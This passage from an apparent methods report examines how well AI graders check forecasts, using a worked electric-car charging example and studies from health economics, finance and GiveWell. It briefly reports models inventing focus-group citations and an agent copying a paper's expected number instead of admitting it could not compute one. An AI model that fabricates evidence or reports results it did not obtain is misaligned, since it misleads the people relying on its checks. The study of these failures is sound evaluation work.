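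Without evidence, a grader can still check whether the document gives a reason for each range, and quote it. It can also check whether the range includes any past values that the document reports, and compare the range with the break-even value. If the planners had tested shares up to 34%, just short of the 34.1% at which their conclusion fails, the grader could fairly ask why they stopped there. But it can't confirm that 27–33% is the right range for this city. *Can a large language model quality control a health economic model* (2026) reports the same limit for single values. A general-purpose model found most of the errors planted in a health-economic model, but it missed some believable wrong numbers that could be caught only by checking an outside source.

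A useful flag for the planners would therefore be conditional. The grader could write that the conclusion fails if the public share exceeds 34.1% or growth exceeds 28.3%, that smaller increases in both together would also overturn it, and that the document gives no range for either. The planners can then look for evidence, which they are more likely to have than the grader.

### How well AI graders recognise a sensitivity analysis

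Health economics provides most of the evidence on this check, because its journals expect studies to report how uncertain their results are. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* (2025), Dun, Couperus and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University had GPT-4o review 110 published economic evaluations. They turned 26 items from CHEERS, a reporting checklist for such studies, into yes-or-no questions and asked the model each one separately. The model had to support every answer with an explanation and a quotation. Two people then rated each answer.

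Going by the lower of the two human ratings, GPT-4o recognised 95% of the papers that met the item about uncertainty and 100% of those that didn't. But it recognised only 10–12% of the papers that described how effects differ between groups of people, or how involving patients had affected the study. It erred the other way on the item about background and objectives, accepting nearly every paper.

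Dun and colleagues think the uncertainty item was easy because authors tend to announce a sensitivity analysis in standard words, such as "we conducted a probabilistic sensitivity analysis". Remarks about fairness or patient involvement are often indirect and scattered over several paragraphs.

There are two reasons not to take the 95% and 100% at face value. One is that the raters often disagreed with each other. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the full rating scale, kappa ranged from −0.07 to 0.43 across the 26 items. It improved when Dun and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no, but only eight items reached moderate agreement or better. They did not settle the disagreements, so the model's overall agreement with people was 72% by the lower ratings and 95% by the higher ones. (The 72%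 seems to count only answers with the top rating. The published counts of right and wrong yes-or-no answers give 78%.)

The other reason is that the raters judged the model's answers without first reviewing the papers themselves. A rater who has just read a confident explanation with a quotation may be inclined to agree with it. To overrule a wrong "no", the rater also had to find the passage the model had missed. Both effects would make the model look better than it was.

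However, the same people rated all 26 items in the same way, so these problems can't easily explain why the model did so much better on uncertainty than on patient involvement. A sensitivity analysis is probably one of the easier things for a grader to recognise, though the exact rates are doubtful. In the PRISMA study by Kataoka and colleagues, where the human assessments didn't start from the model's answers, Qwen3-Max detected only about three-quarters of the missing sensitivity analyses.

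Dun and colleagues also trace some of the disagreement to items that ask for two things at once, because it is unclear how to answer when a paper provides only one. A forecast grader can avoid this by asking separately whether the document gives a range for an input and whether it gives a reason for the range.

Tests with the Drummond checklist are much smaller. *Evaluating the Performance of an Artificial Intelligence A-Powered Tool for Assessing Quality* (Arregui and Koufopoulou, 2025) compared an AI tool with trained reviewers on eight economic evaluations. Median agreement was 94.3% (33 of 35 items), but agreement on one evaluation was only 65.7%. The approach to sensitivity analysis was one of the main points of disagreement, often because the evaluation was unclear or left out information.

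Phan and Lunan (2026), in *Agreement Between Artificial Intelligence and Human Assessment in Quality Appraisal*, found lower agreement on ten evaluations of leukaemia treatments. It was 77% at first and 82% after they revised the instructions to address the disagreements. Even with the revised instructions, agreement was only 77% on analysis and interpretation, the part of the checklist that covers sensitivity analysis, compared with 97% on study design. The items with the worst agreement called for judgement, such as whether a study had justified its discount rate. Phan and Lunan did not name sensitivity analysis among these items, so the two comparisons differ on how difficult it is.

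Another test, *Harnessing AI for quality assessment in economic literature reviews*, used GPT-4o with a ten-item version of the checklist. The model repeatedly credited articles with information they didn't contain. The test covered only five articles, so it is weak evidence by itself, but a grader that makes this error would be a poor choice for finding a missing analysis.

### Present or adequate

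Even a perfect score on the CHEERS item would answer only the first of the five questions. According to Dun and colleagues, the checklist's designers meant it for noting the page where a study reports each item. A study can therefore satisfy the uncertainty item with an analysis that varies the wrong inputs over unjustified ranges.

Another checklist, with 35 items, has the same limit as CHEERS. Chansaengpetch, Stirk and Armstrong (2026) used it in *Cost-effectiveness of digital breast tomosynthesis versus digital mammography for breast cancer screening* to review ten economic evaluations. They caution that it covers the quality of a study's reporting and that its designers did not intend it to test the study's methods.

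There is less evidence on whether AI graders can judge if a sensitivity analysis is adequate. The most relevant evidence comes from drug appraisals in England, where companies send cost-effectiveness models to NICE, the body that recommends treatments for public funding, and independent assessors criticise them. *Mock EAG-style reviews using generative AI to anticipate HTA critique* (2026) tested a system that writes such a critique in advance. Of the 19 issues the system raised, 16 were valid. That precision is good, but the issues covered the whole submission, so the result doesn't show how well the system judges sensitivity analyses in particular.

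*The scenario analyses you forgot are the ones the EAG runs* describes a more direct test. Its reference list comes from completed appraisals of cancer drugs and includes the scenarios that companies submitted and the additional analyses that assessors requested. A grader can read a company's submission and propose missing analyses, and the tester can compare those proposals with the assessors' requests. A forecasting team could do the same with old forecasts if it has kept the reviewers' comments.

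A team without such records can test a grader by planting weaknesses in a sound sensitivity analysis. From a corrected version of the electric-car document, it could make one copy without the analysis, one that no longer varies the public share, one without the reasons for the ranges, and one that keeps only the middle row and column of the nine-cell table. A grader that flags only the first copy can detect a missing analysis, but a person still has to judge whether an existing one is adequate.

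## Checking inputs against their sources

Every calculation so far has started from the planners' figure of 20,000 electric cars in 2025. Their source is the city's vehicle register, where the figure is 24,000. The correction carries through the whole forecast:

| Quantity | With 20,000 cars | With 24,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars in 2030 | 61,035 | 73,242 |
| All charging in 2030 | 131.8 GWh | 158.2 GWh |
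| Public charging in 2030 | 39.6 GWh | 47.5 GWh |
| Planned network of 45 GWh | Large enough | Too small |

This is the most serious of the document's four faults because it is enough by itself to overturn the conclusion. It is also the only one that is not visible in the document itself, because the figures in each column agree with one another.

### Why the document cannot settle the question

A grader that has only the document can't tell whether the planners copied a number correctly from its source. For example, planners in two cities might both write that their city has 20,000 electric cars, when one city's register lists 20,000 and the other's lists 24,000. If both teams then do the same calculation and write the same text, their documents are identical, so the grader must give both the same verdict.

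Some graders' answers vary from run to run, but this doesn't help, because they are still equally likely to flag either city's count. Suppose a grader reads 100 such documents, 10 of which have a miscopied count, and flags a fifth of the 100 counts. On average, it will flag 2 of the 10 wrong counts and 18 of the 90 right ones. Its precision is 10%, the same as if it chose documents at random.

A grader that has only the document can't check an input against its source, even with better instructions or longer reasoning. It should therefore never report that an input is correct, only that nothing in the document contradicts it.

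In practice, a language model can also use what it learned in training, which may include the true value or facts that make the stated one implausible. If the planners had written 2,000,000 electric cars for a city of 400,000 people, the grader could flag the number without seeing the register. But 20,000 and 24,000 are both plausible, so without the register, the grader could identify the correct figure only if it had learned it in training.

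Models recall well-known numbers best, and a city's car count is not one of them. In *Total Recall*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for past US economic statistics without web access. Its answers for unemployment and consumer prices were fairly accurate back to the Second World War. It did much worse on GDP growth, where it missed many short-term swings and blended first published values with later revisions, whichever it was asked for. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) also found that models could recall exact economic and financial values from the period their training data covered.

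Even when a grader recalls a number, that number may be from another year or an earlier version. If it differs from the one in the document, the grader has good reason to open the source, but not enough evidence to call the document wrong.

### What a model missed in a large spreadsheet

A test on a health-economic model shows how much this blind spot matters. In *Can a large language model quality control a health economic model*, Ribes, Szende and colleagues planted 72 errors in a real cost-effectiveness model for cancer treatment, a workbook with 24 sheets and about 91,000 formula cells. The errors included broken formulas, numbers typed in place of formulas, references to the wrong cell, faulty logic, and mistakes in copying or units. Some copies of the workbook had one error each, and another had all 72. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each copy three times, with plain prompts and no extra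 tools.

| Errors found | One error per copy | All 72 in one copy |
|---|---|---|
| In at least two of the three rounds | 58 (81%) | 33 (46%) |
| In at least one round | 64 (89%) | 51 (71%) |

When each copy contained one error, the model was quite consistent. It found between 56 and 60 errors in each round, and it gave 59 of the 72 errors the same verdict every time. It found nearly all the logic errors, syntax errors and typed-in numbers, and did worst on copying and unit errors.

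By the majority count, it missed 14 errors. In each case, the altered cell contained a valid formula that returned a believable number. Ribes and colleagues describe four kinds:

- values that a reviewer could check only against an outside source
- wrong labels or units with no other sign of a mistake
- isolated cells with no similar cells to compare them with
- references to the wrong cell that still gave a plausible result

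The same-document argument fully covers only the first kind. A reviewer could in principle catch a reference to the wrong cell by tracing the formula, even if the result looks fine. The published counts also imply that six of the 14 errors were found in one round and eight in none. The median review flagged only eight cells, so the six detections were probably not lucky guesses. Some of the missed errors were therefore hard, but not impossible, to find.

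The drop from 81% to 46% suggests that the grader misses a larger share of the errors when a document has many, probably because the model reports a limited number of problems per review, whatever the total. Extra rounds also helped more on the crowded copy, where counting every error found at least once added 18 errors, compared with six when each copy had one error. Running the grader again is therefore worthwhile after correcting a badly flawed forecast.

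Ribes and colleagues expect that giving the model the source documents would narrow the gap, but they did not test this. *When AI Gets HEOR Wrong* (2026), which classifies AI errors in health economics, supports the idea. It describes the riskiest errors as those that look right on reading, and recommends recalculating numbers independently and tracing them to their sources.

### Giving the grader the model or its code

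Several teams have given graders the working model behind a result, which is more than most forecast reviewers get. In *Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent*, Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues planted 40 errors in two health-economic models of more than 100,000 cells each. Their agent found 38, two senior health economists found 22 in five hours, and a general-purpose LLM that couldn't run the calculations found 18. Of the ten errors that showed up only on recalculation, the agent found nine, the economists five and the LLM two. About 85% of the agent's flags were right, compared with 31% of the LLM's. The team was testing its own product, and it says the economists would have found more errors if they had been given days, as is usual for such reviews.

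Two other agents did well. In Pandey, Kaur and Singh's *Automated Technical Verification of Health Economic Models Using a Generative-AI Agent*, an agent found 88% of 120 errors planted in 25 models. It took nine minutes per model, while experts took about six hours. *Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models*, by Verhoek, Serip and Zhang, reports that an agent at the drug company AstraZeneca reviewed four real models and raised every major and moderate issue that human reviewers had raised. That comparison can't reveal wrong inputs that both the agent and the reviewers accepted.

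These results are mostly about calculations, not inputs, and Pandey and colleagues leave the comparison with outside evidence to people.

The code can still expose a difference between what the forecasters wrote and what they calculated. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (*SciCoQA*, 2026) gave 22 models scientific papers with their code and asked them to find meaningful mismatches between the two. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of 92 real mismatches. For a sample of 20 papers, the researchers also checked the models' additional findings. In that sample, 88% of GPT-5's flags were right, but it found only 51% of the known mismatches. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Dude*, 2026) later improved both detection and precision by up to 22.8% with a system of several agents.

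Models had the most trouble with steps that were in the code but not in the paper. The planners' public share is this kind of omission, since it must be in their spreadsheet but is not in their document. A grader with the spreadsheet can list the inputs in its formulas and look for each one in the document.

AI help doesn't necessarily make human reviewers better at finding errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that reproduced published social science results. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results and teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%, but the assisted teams found fewer major errors. Teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT reproduced 37%. More recent agents do far better, at least when the materials are complete. Claude Code reproduced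 93.4% of the results in a test by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*.

### Matching a number to its source

To check an input itself, the grader has to open the place it came from:

1. Write down what the forecast needs, including the definition, date, unit and population.
2. Open the cited page and save a copy.
3. Find the figure that fits the description, and quote it with its headings and notes.
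4. Convert it to the unit in the document and compare the two values, allowing for rounding.
5. If they differ, recalculate the forecast with the value from the source.

The first step matters because a source often contains several similar numbers. Suppose the register has these entries for the end of 2025:

| Entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Privately owned electric cars in the city | 20,000 |
| All electric cars in the city | 24,000 |
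| All electric cars and plug-in hybrids in the city | 33,000 |
| All electric cars in the city and its suburbs | 39,000 |

A grader that searches this page for "20,000" will find it and may report that the register supports the planners' figure. But the planners seem to have copied the first row, and the forecast needs the second because company cars need charging too.

Similar mix-ups are common in other fields. *VeriFin* (2026), which describes a system for checking financial claims, warns that a plausible answer may rest on the wrong year, scale, sign or definition. The system therefore stores each value from a company's filing with its concept, period, unit and context. In *Automating Model Parameterisation for Health Economic Models*, Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues used an AI system to extract inputs from medical papers and compared them with values people had extracted. Most of the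 differences concerned context, such as which subgroup of patients a number described or when the outcome was measured.

Wrong units can be just as misleading. In 2024, researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a widely reported forecast of the economic damage from climate change. Its data for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999 came from UN reports. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that these data were converted using market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for differences in prices. This produced a large false jump between 1999 and 2000, and the paper still passed peer review.

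After correcting the data and adding some controls, PIK puts the income loss by mid-century at 17% instead of 19%. The data error seems to have had a much larger effect on the forecast for 2100. According to Retraction Watch (2025), critics pointed out that the projected 62% loss of global GDP was about three times earlier estimates, and that removing Uzbekistan brought the results into line with them. The authors retracted the paper in December 2025, after another critic showed that it also understated the uncertainty. A grader that only confirmed the numbers in the UN reports would have missed the bad conversion, so a grader needs to repeat every step between the source and the model.

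It is also safer to hide the document's value from the grader until it has found the one in the source. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code was missing. Claude Code recognised this every time when it had only the research files. When it also had the published paper, its success rate fell to 63.3%, because it tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that it couldn't calculate one. A grader that knows the planners wrote 20,000 could similarly report that number as the source's value when it can't read the source.

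A program should open the sources itself, because enforced retrieval helped the system built by Zubeldia and colleagues with literature that models didn't already know. One model can then receive the description from the first step and the source page, and a short script can compare its answer with the document.

The result of the comparison needs more than two labels. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) uses five for claims checked against company filings, and they work for a forecast as well:

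| Label | Possible example from the electric-car document |
|---|---|
| Verified | 0.18 kWh per km, where the source gives 18 kWh per 100 km |
| Partially verified | 12,000 km a year, where the source gives this average for all cars, not just electric ones |
| Unverified | A public share of 30%, with no matching figure in the source |
| Refuted | 20,000 cars, where the register gives 24,000 |
| Not applicable | "The network is large enough", which is a conclusion and not a sourced number |

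Separating "unverified" claims from "refuted" ones prevents many false alarms. One of the investment memos gave an average purchase of $89.11. The filings had no directly matching figure, so the number was unverified, but it could still have been right. Another claim, that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, was labeled "refuted" because the filing did disclose it.

A file that the grader can't read also belongs under "unverified". *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes about 7,000 automated checks on 200 applications. On average, 76% needed no human follow-up, but the failures included unreadable files and missed errors.

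### When the source is unavailable, revised or wrong

Some sources are private. If the planners took their 30% public share from a charging company's customer records, the grader can't open those records, and the company may have good reasons not to release them. A reviewer can instead ask the company to run an agreed query and report the result with the dates and the number of charging sessions. The verdict should then make clear that the company confirmed its own figure.

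A paywall is a smaller obstacle, because a person with a subscription can look up the number and copy out the passage. But the publisher's licence may not allow AI processing. *An End-to-End LLM Pipeline for Health Economic Technical Reports* describes a system at AstraZeneca that checks the licence before a model reads a paper and, if AI processing isn't allowed, flags the paper so that somebody can substitute another source. A substitute can show whether an input is about right, but not whether the forecasters copied the original correctly.

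An expert's estimate may have no source except the expert. The grader can still check whether the document names the expert, gives the date and the question they answered, and reports their answer accurately. These checks can confirm what the expert said but not whether the estimate is right, because there is no published true value to compare it with.

If an input remains unverified, the grader's flag should include the break-even value. If the register had been offline, the grader could have written that it was unable to check the number of cars and that the conclusion fails if there are more than 22,756. The planners would then know to look up the number of cars before they build anything.

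Even when a grader can open the source, it may find a different number from the one the forecasters saw, because agencies revise their statistics. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) reports that US agencies revised each payroll figure an average of 12.9 times and each GDP figure 10.3 times, but each unemployment figure only 1.9 times. A grader that compares an old forecast with today's GDP data could easily mistake a revision for a copying error by the forecasters.

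The grader should therefore ask whether the forecasters copied the inputs correctly and whether the forecast still holds. To answer the first question, it needs the version of the data that was available when they wrote. For US economic data, the ALFRED database keeps every published value with its release date. To answer the second, the grader should recalculate the forecast with the latest value. If a forecast passes only the first check, it needs an update but contains no copying error.

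Finally, the source can be wrong. In May 2025, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) reported that consumer prices had risen by 3.5% in the year to April. Two weeks later, it added a notice that the transport department had supplied faulty data, which overstated how many vehicles were subject to first-year tax rates. The correct figure was 3.4%, but the ONS doesn't revise this statistic, so it left the published 3.5% in place. The ONS bulletin for May repeated that figure and explained the error.

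A grader that compares only the numbers would mark 3.5% as verified, since the forecaster would have copied it correctly. The grader has to read the notice to learn that the figure is too high. There was no notice in the first two weeks, so the same-document argument applied to the source as well. Correct and faulty vehicle data could both have led to a page showing 3.5%, and nobody could have told from the page whether the data were correct.

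The transport department's published statistics were correct, so checking against them might have exposed the faulty data. Tracing inputs back another step makes sense for the few that could reverse the conclusion, but doing it for every input would take too long. The city's planners could compare the register's 24,000 cars with an independent count, such as the number of electric cars insured in the city.

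## Judging whether an assumption is reasonable

Once the planners correct the number of cars, their conclusion depends on the growth rate. At 25% a year, the city will need more than the planned network's 45 GWh in 2030, but at the summary's 22%, it will need only 42.0 GWh. The break-even rate is now 23.7%. A grader can't look up the right rate, because the growth hasn't happened yet, so it has to judge whether 25% is reasonable.

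### What the judgement requires

A good place to start is the *base rate*, which is how often something happened in comparable cases. The planners could find 20 cities that once had the same share of electric cars as theirs and count how many then had growth of at least 25% a year for five years. If only three did, 25% is a high assumption, and the planners need a reason to think their city will be another exception. The starting shares have to be similar because fast growth is much easier when hardly anyone has an electric car.

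Physical and institutional limits can rule out some values. At 25% growth a year, the number of electric cars would rise by about 14,600 in the final year, from 58,600 to 73,200. If people and companies in the city buy only 12,000 new cars of any kind each year, that can't happen unless many used electric cars arrive from elsewhere. A fixed subsidy budget could also limit growth.

It also helps to know what usually goes wrong in the field. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark built on real financial tasks, human experts produced models that worked mechanically but sometimes used a constant growth rate without a clear reason, or a short historical average despite a visible trend. The charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed its own work and found that it had sometimes done too little research on whether people would have got bed nets or vaccines from another source anyway, according to its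 *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025). Checking the arithmetic would not reveal that mistake, but someone who knows about it will look for it in the next forecast.

For the planners' 25%, the useful evidence would include:

| Evidence | Would support 25% | Would undermine 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the city since 2020 | Steady at about 25% | Lower every year |
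| Cities that reached the same share earlier | Most kept growing at 25% or more | Most slowed down |
| New cars bought in the city each year | Well above 15,000 | About 12,000 |
| Subsidies and taxes | Fixed until 2030 | A subsidy that ends in 2027 |
| Current owners | Many live in flats | Nearly all have a private driveway |

The planners' document gives the rate in one row of a table but includes no earlier car counts, sales figures or comparison with other cities.

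*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests AI-written investment research, tells its grader to check whether assumptions are explicit, justified and specific. A justified assumption has support from several years of history, comparable companies or a cited source. The planners state their growth rate explicitly, but they don't justify it or say what will cause the growth. A grader can report this without knowing anything about cars. It should call the assumption unsupported, which doesn't mean the assumption is unreasonable.

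A grader without search tools has to rely on base rates it remembers. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six then-leading models to estimate real-world quantities and state how uncertain they were. The estimates were about as informative as five samples of real data. A grader's memory of how fast electric cars spread might therefore be about as informative as looking up five cities, and a search could easily improve on it. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so it is a poor guide to which estimates to trust.

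A single expert's figure isn't a reliable standard either. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared financial models that different professionals had built for the same company. In the median pair, only a third of the figures agreed within ordinary tolerances. Agreement was highest for the risk-free interest rate (66% of pairs), which analysts can largely observe in the market, and lowest for the overall discount rate (13%), which takes several judgements.

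Lu and colleagues therefore score some assumptions against a range taken from professional practice, such as the 10th to the 90th percentile of the values that analysts use in the same industry. A forecast grader could build a similar range from growth rates in comparable cities and flag any assumed rate outside it, such as 60%. But a range of 12% to 31% would include both of the planners' rates and the break-even value between them, so the grader couldn't use it to tell whether the network is large enough.

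### Spotting an implausible curve

Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of AI graders on plausibility. In *The Forecast Critic*, they showed five models a plot of past values with a forecast attached and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. A large retailer makes far more forecasts of product demand than people can inspect, and the researchers, most of them at Amazon, wanted a way to screen them.

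The researchers generated artificial data from mathematical curves and damaged half of the forecasts in one of four ways: moving the forecast up or down, changing its slope, stretching or compressing its cycles, or adding random spikes. They discarded the mildest quarter of the damaged forecasts so that the remaining errors would be visible.

The models were best at detecting a wrong slope, with F1 scores above 0.9 out of 1. They could generally detect shifts and spikes but struggled with stretched or compressed cycles, which a person found easy. When the test mixed all four kinds of damage, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.88 and the human scored 0.97. The human score comes from one expert annotator, so it is only a rough benchmark. Newer and larger Claude models did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

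In another experiment, the models also received the dates of past and future sales promotions. The best F1 score was 0.84. All the models had the most trouble when past promotions had raised sales but the forecast showed no rise for the next one. This is another case of graders failing to notice that something is missing, and Bhan and colleagues consider it especially concerning because a retailer would badly want to catch this error.

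The researchers then had the models judge 1,000 forecasts of real product sales. At first the models called the vast majority unreasonable, so the researchers told them to flag only obvious errors. The share flagged still ranged from 2% for Llama 4 Maverick to nearly 40% for Claude Opus 4. The median error of the flagged forecasts was 17–74% higher than that of the others, depending on the model, but every model also accepted some forecasts that turned out to be very inaccurate.

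These experiments don't show whether a model can recognise a wrong assumption. On a chart, growth of 22% and growth of 25% are both smooth curves, and neither looks wrong. The 30% public share wouldn't appear on a chart of car numbers. The artificial curves also weren't about any subject, so knowledge of a field couldn't help.

Under the instructions, a reasonable forecast should generally follow the direction of the past data, so a sound forecast may look worse than a bad one. If the city's subsidy ends in 2027, a forecast that correctly shows growth levelling off could look less reasonable than one that continues the old trend.

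### GiveWell's trial

GiveWell tested AI on a task much closer to judging assumptions. The charity evaluator decides which health programmes to fund partly by estimating how much good they will do per dollar, and those estimates depend on many uncertain inputs. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a trial from May to September 2025 in which its staff asked language models to find weaknesses in this work.

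For each of six areas, a model first wrote a 15–20 page summary of the academic literature. A model then received the summary and GiveWell's own reports. It had to generate 20–30 possible critiques, check whether the reports already covered them, estimate how much each one mattered and select the best 15. Finally, GiveWell's researchers read the results. They found ChatGPT 5 Pro more consistently useful than Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

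| Area | Critiques | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | About 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treating acute malnutrition | About 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | About 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | About 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Three sets | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | About 15 | 3 | 1 |

About 15% of the AI critiques of GiveWell's work were useful. The rest were unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or were based on misunderstandings of its work, such as criticisms of data it doesn't use. By December 2025, staff thought the useful share had risen to around 30% with newer models, but this was an informal impression.

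Some of the good critiques couldn't have come from checking the arithmetic. One was that programmes weigh malnourished children when they are at their worst, so some would gain weight without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate of the benefit. Another was that better housing might explain part of the fall in malaria that researchers credit to bed nets. A similar critique of the electric-car forecast might be that a one-off subsidy caused the recent growth.

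GiveWell's staff had already thought of 11 of the 17 issues worth investigating. GiveWell says those 11 were in neither the material it gave the models nor its public writing on the topics, so the models weren't simply repeating its views.

However, the models often invented details. One critique argued that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less keen to invest in piped water, and cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place. The staff still found the concern plausible, so a reviewer has to check the evidence and the idea separately.

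The effect sizes were unreliable too. A model might generate a claim that a problem "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%" without a solid basis. GiveWell suspects this was because the models couldn't work with its complex spreadsheets. A grader that can run the forecast's formula should calculate the effect instead of estimating it.

The models helped most where GiveWell's staff had read less of the literature. On syphilis, they found studies that the staff hadn't seen. They rarely raised anything new on bed nets, which GiveWell has researched thoroughly. GiveWell also had little success with malaria vaccines, which are too recent to have much published research. The models seem to have worked largely by comparing GiveWell's reports with the literature, so they need relevant studies to draw on. There may be plenty of research on why people buy electric cars, but probably very little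 on one particular city.

The process took about 75 minutes of staff time per area, or roughly half an hour for each issue worth investigating. That is a modest amount of time if the alternative is no review. But the trial doesn't provide a detection rate, since nobody knows how many weaknesses the models missed. The 15% also isn't strictly a measure of precision, because an issue worth investigating may turn out not to be an error.

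### Was the workflow at fault?

A developer argued that GiveWell had blamed the wrong thing. In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, he wrote that the trouble came from giving one model all the material and asking it to do everything in one pass. He built an alternative with six stages:

1. One agent splits the topic into narrow questions.
2. A separate agent investigates each question, with notes on what GiveWell already does.
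3. Another agent checks every citation and factual claim.
4. Another runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how much each issue could change the result.
5. A pair of agents argues over each critique.
6. The last agent writes up the critiques that survive.

This design addresses each of GiveWell's complaints, and its separate checks are consistent with other researchers' findings about enforced retrieval and running code. On water chlorination, the system produced 31 critiques. Thirty passed the citation check, and 28 remained after the argument. The developer compared this success rate of about 90% with GiveWell's 15–30% and reported no invented citations. The run cost about $30.

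GiveWell's figure is the share of critiques that its researchers considered useful, while the 90% is the share that passed the system's own filters. A system that approved everything would score 100% on the second measure, and the developer acknowledges that the filters may be too permissive.

The two systems also differed in more than their workflow. GiveWell preferred ChatGPT 5 Pro, while the new system used Claude. The developer told a reader that any decent model would have given the same result, but the post includes no test of that. The new system was also given GiveWell's published AI critiques, which already contained one of the new system's four most important findings, that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine.

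A fair test would run the same model through both workflows on the same documents. GiveWell's researchers would then rate the critiques without knowing which workflow produced each one.

Some evidence supports the developer's view. Phillips, replying for GiveWell, said that it had since built its own system with several agents and that this system performed better than the one in the trial, but he gave no figures. In an August 2026 podcast, GiveWell said that a model its staff had trained could catch errors in its cost-effectiveness calculations, with human oversight, but that GiveWell had had "more limited success" using AI to critique its research. A better workflow seems to help, but judging the research still seems harder for AI than checking the calculations.

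### When the grader already knows the outcome

A forecasting team might want to test a grader on old forecasts because it can see which assumptions turned out to be wrong, but the grader may know this too. If it reads a 2019 forecast that assumes steady growth in air travel in 2020, it could call the assumption reckless because it learned about the pandemic in training. The team would then wrongly credit it with good judgement.

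Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' *training cutoff*, the date when their training data ends, and others after it. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the earlier events.

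Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem either. Almost 99% of the written reasoning from models trained to reason at length didn't mention later events, yet these models kept a larger advantage than the others.

Part of that remaining advantage may be legitimate. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older of these questions. A model has more information about the world shortly before its cutoff than about the world a year later, so comparing scores before and after the cutoff can't show how much it benefited from having the outcomes in its training data. Zhang and Stadie recommend adding an outside reference, such as a similar model with an earlier cutoff.

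Even a vague memory of the outcome can badly distort a test. Suppose a model that didn't remember an event would give it a 30% chance, and the event happened. Its squared error would be (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the error falls by three-quarters, to (1 − 0.65)² = 0.1225. In general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error.

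*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) presents a test for this kind of memory. A model is given only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and is asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. It can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures the model's confidence that it can recall the outcome.

For example, Kodak's shares soared on July 29, 2020, after news of a large government loan. Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 99.99% without seeing any news. Its training data ends in December 2023, and for dates in 2024 the combined probability was practically zero in all 7,806 queries.

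The second part of the test checks whether this memory affects the forecasts:

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × memory + β₃ × (forecast × memory)

If β₃ is above zero, the forecasts predict outcomes better where the memory is stronger, which suggests that the model is using that memory. Gao and colleagues found this pattern when a model predicted share prices from news headlines. Increasing the memory score by one standard deviation strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about a third. The effect disappeared for 2024.

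The same idea would work for a grader. If the city had published a forecast in 2018 of 15,000 electric cars by 2023, a tester could ask the grader, without showing it the document, whether the actual number in 2023 was above or below 15,000. The forecast is unsuitable for the test if the grader answers confidently. An answer of "unknown" suggests that the forecast is suitable but doesn't prove it, because the grader may still have learned in training that electric cars sold well across the country.

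Search tools can also leak outcomes. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Investor's Last Exam*, describe a model that searched for pages from before March 24, 2026, and received one from July with the sales figures it was supposed to predict. They avoid this with an archive that stores every version of a document with the time it became available.

The choice of forecasts can also give away the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns about this for forecasting questions that people write with hindsight. If a tester picks old forecasts that are famous for being too optimistic, a grader that labels every forecast too optimistic will get a perfect score. It is safer to use all of a team's forecasts from a certain period whose outcomes became known after the grader's cutoff.

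### Whether stronger models can replace the expert

Some evidence suggests that human experts are becoming less necessary. GiveWell informally estimated that the share of AI critiques that were useful doubled within months, mainly because newer models fabricated less and interpreted its work more accurately. In early 2026, it expected an AI first pass to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of the year. Expert judgment is also a less reliable standard than it may seem, as the disagreements between financial analysts show. In Karvetski and colleagues' study of forecasting explanations, a language model's scores predicted accuracy better than human ratings did.

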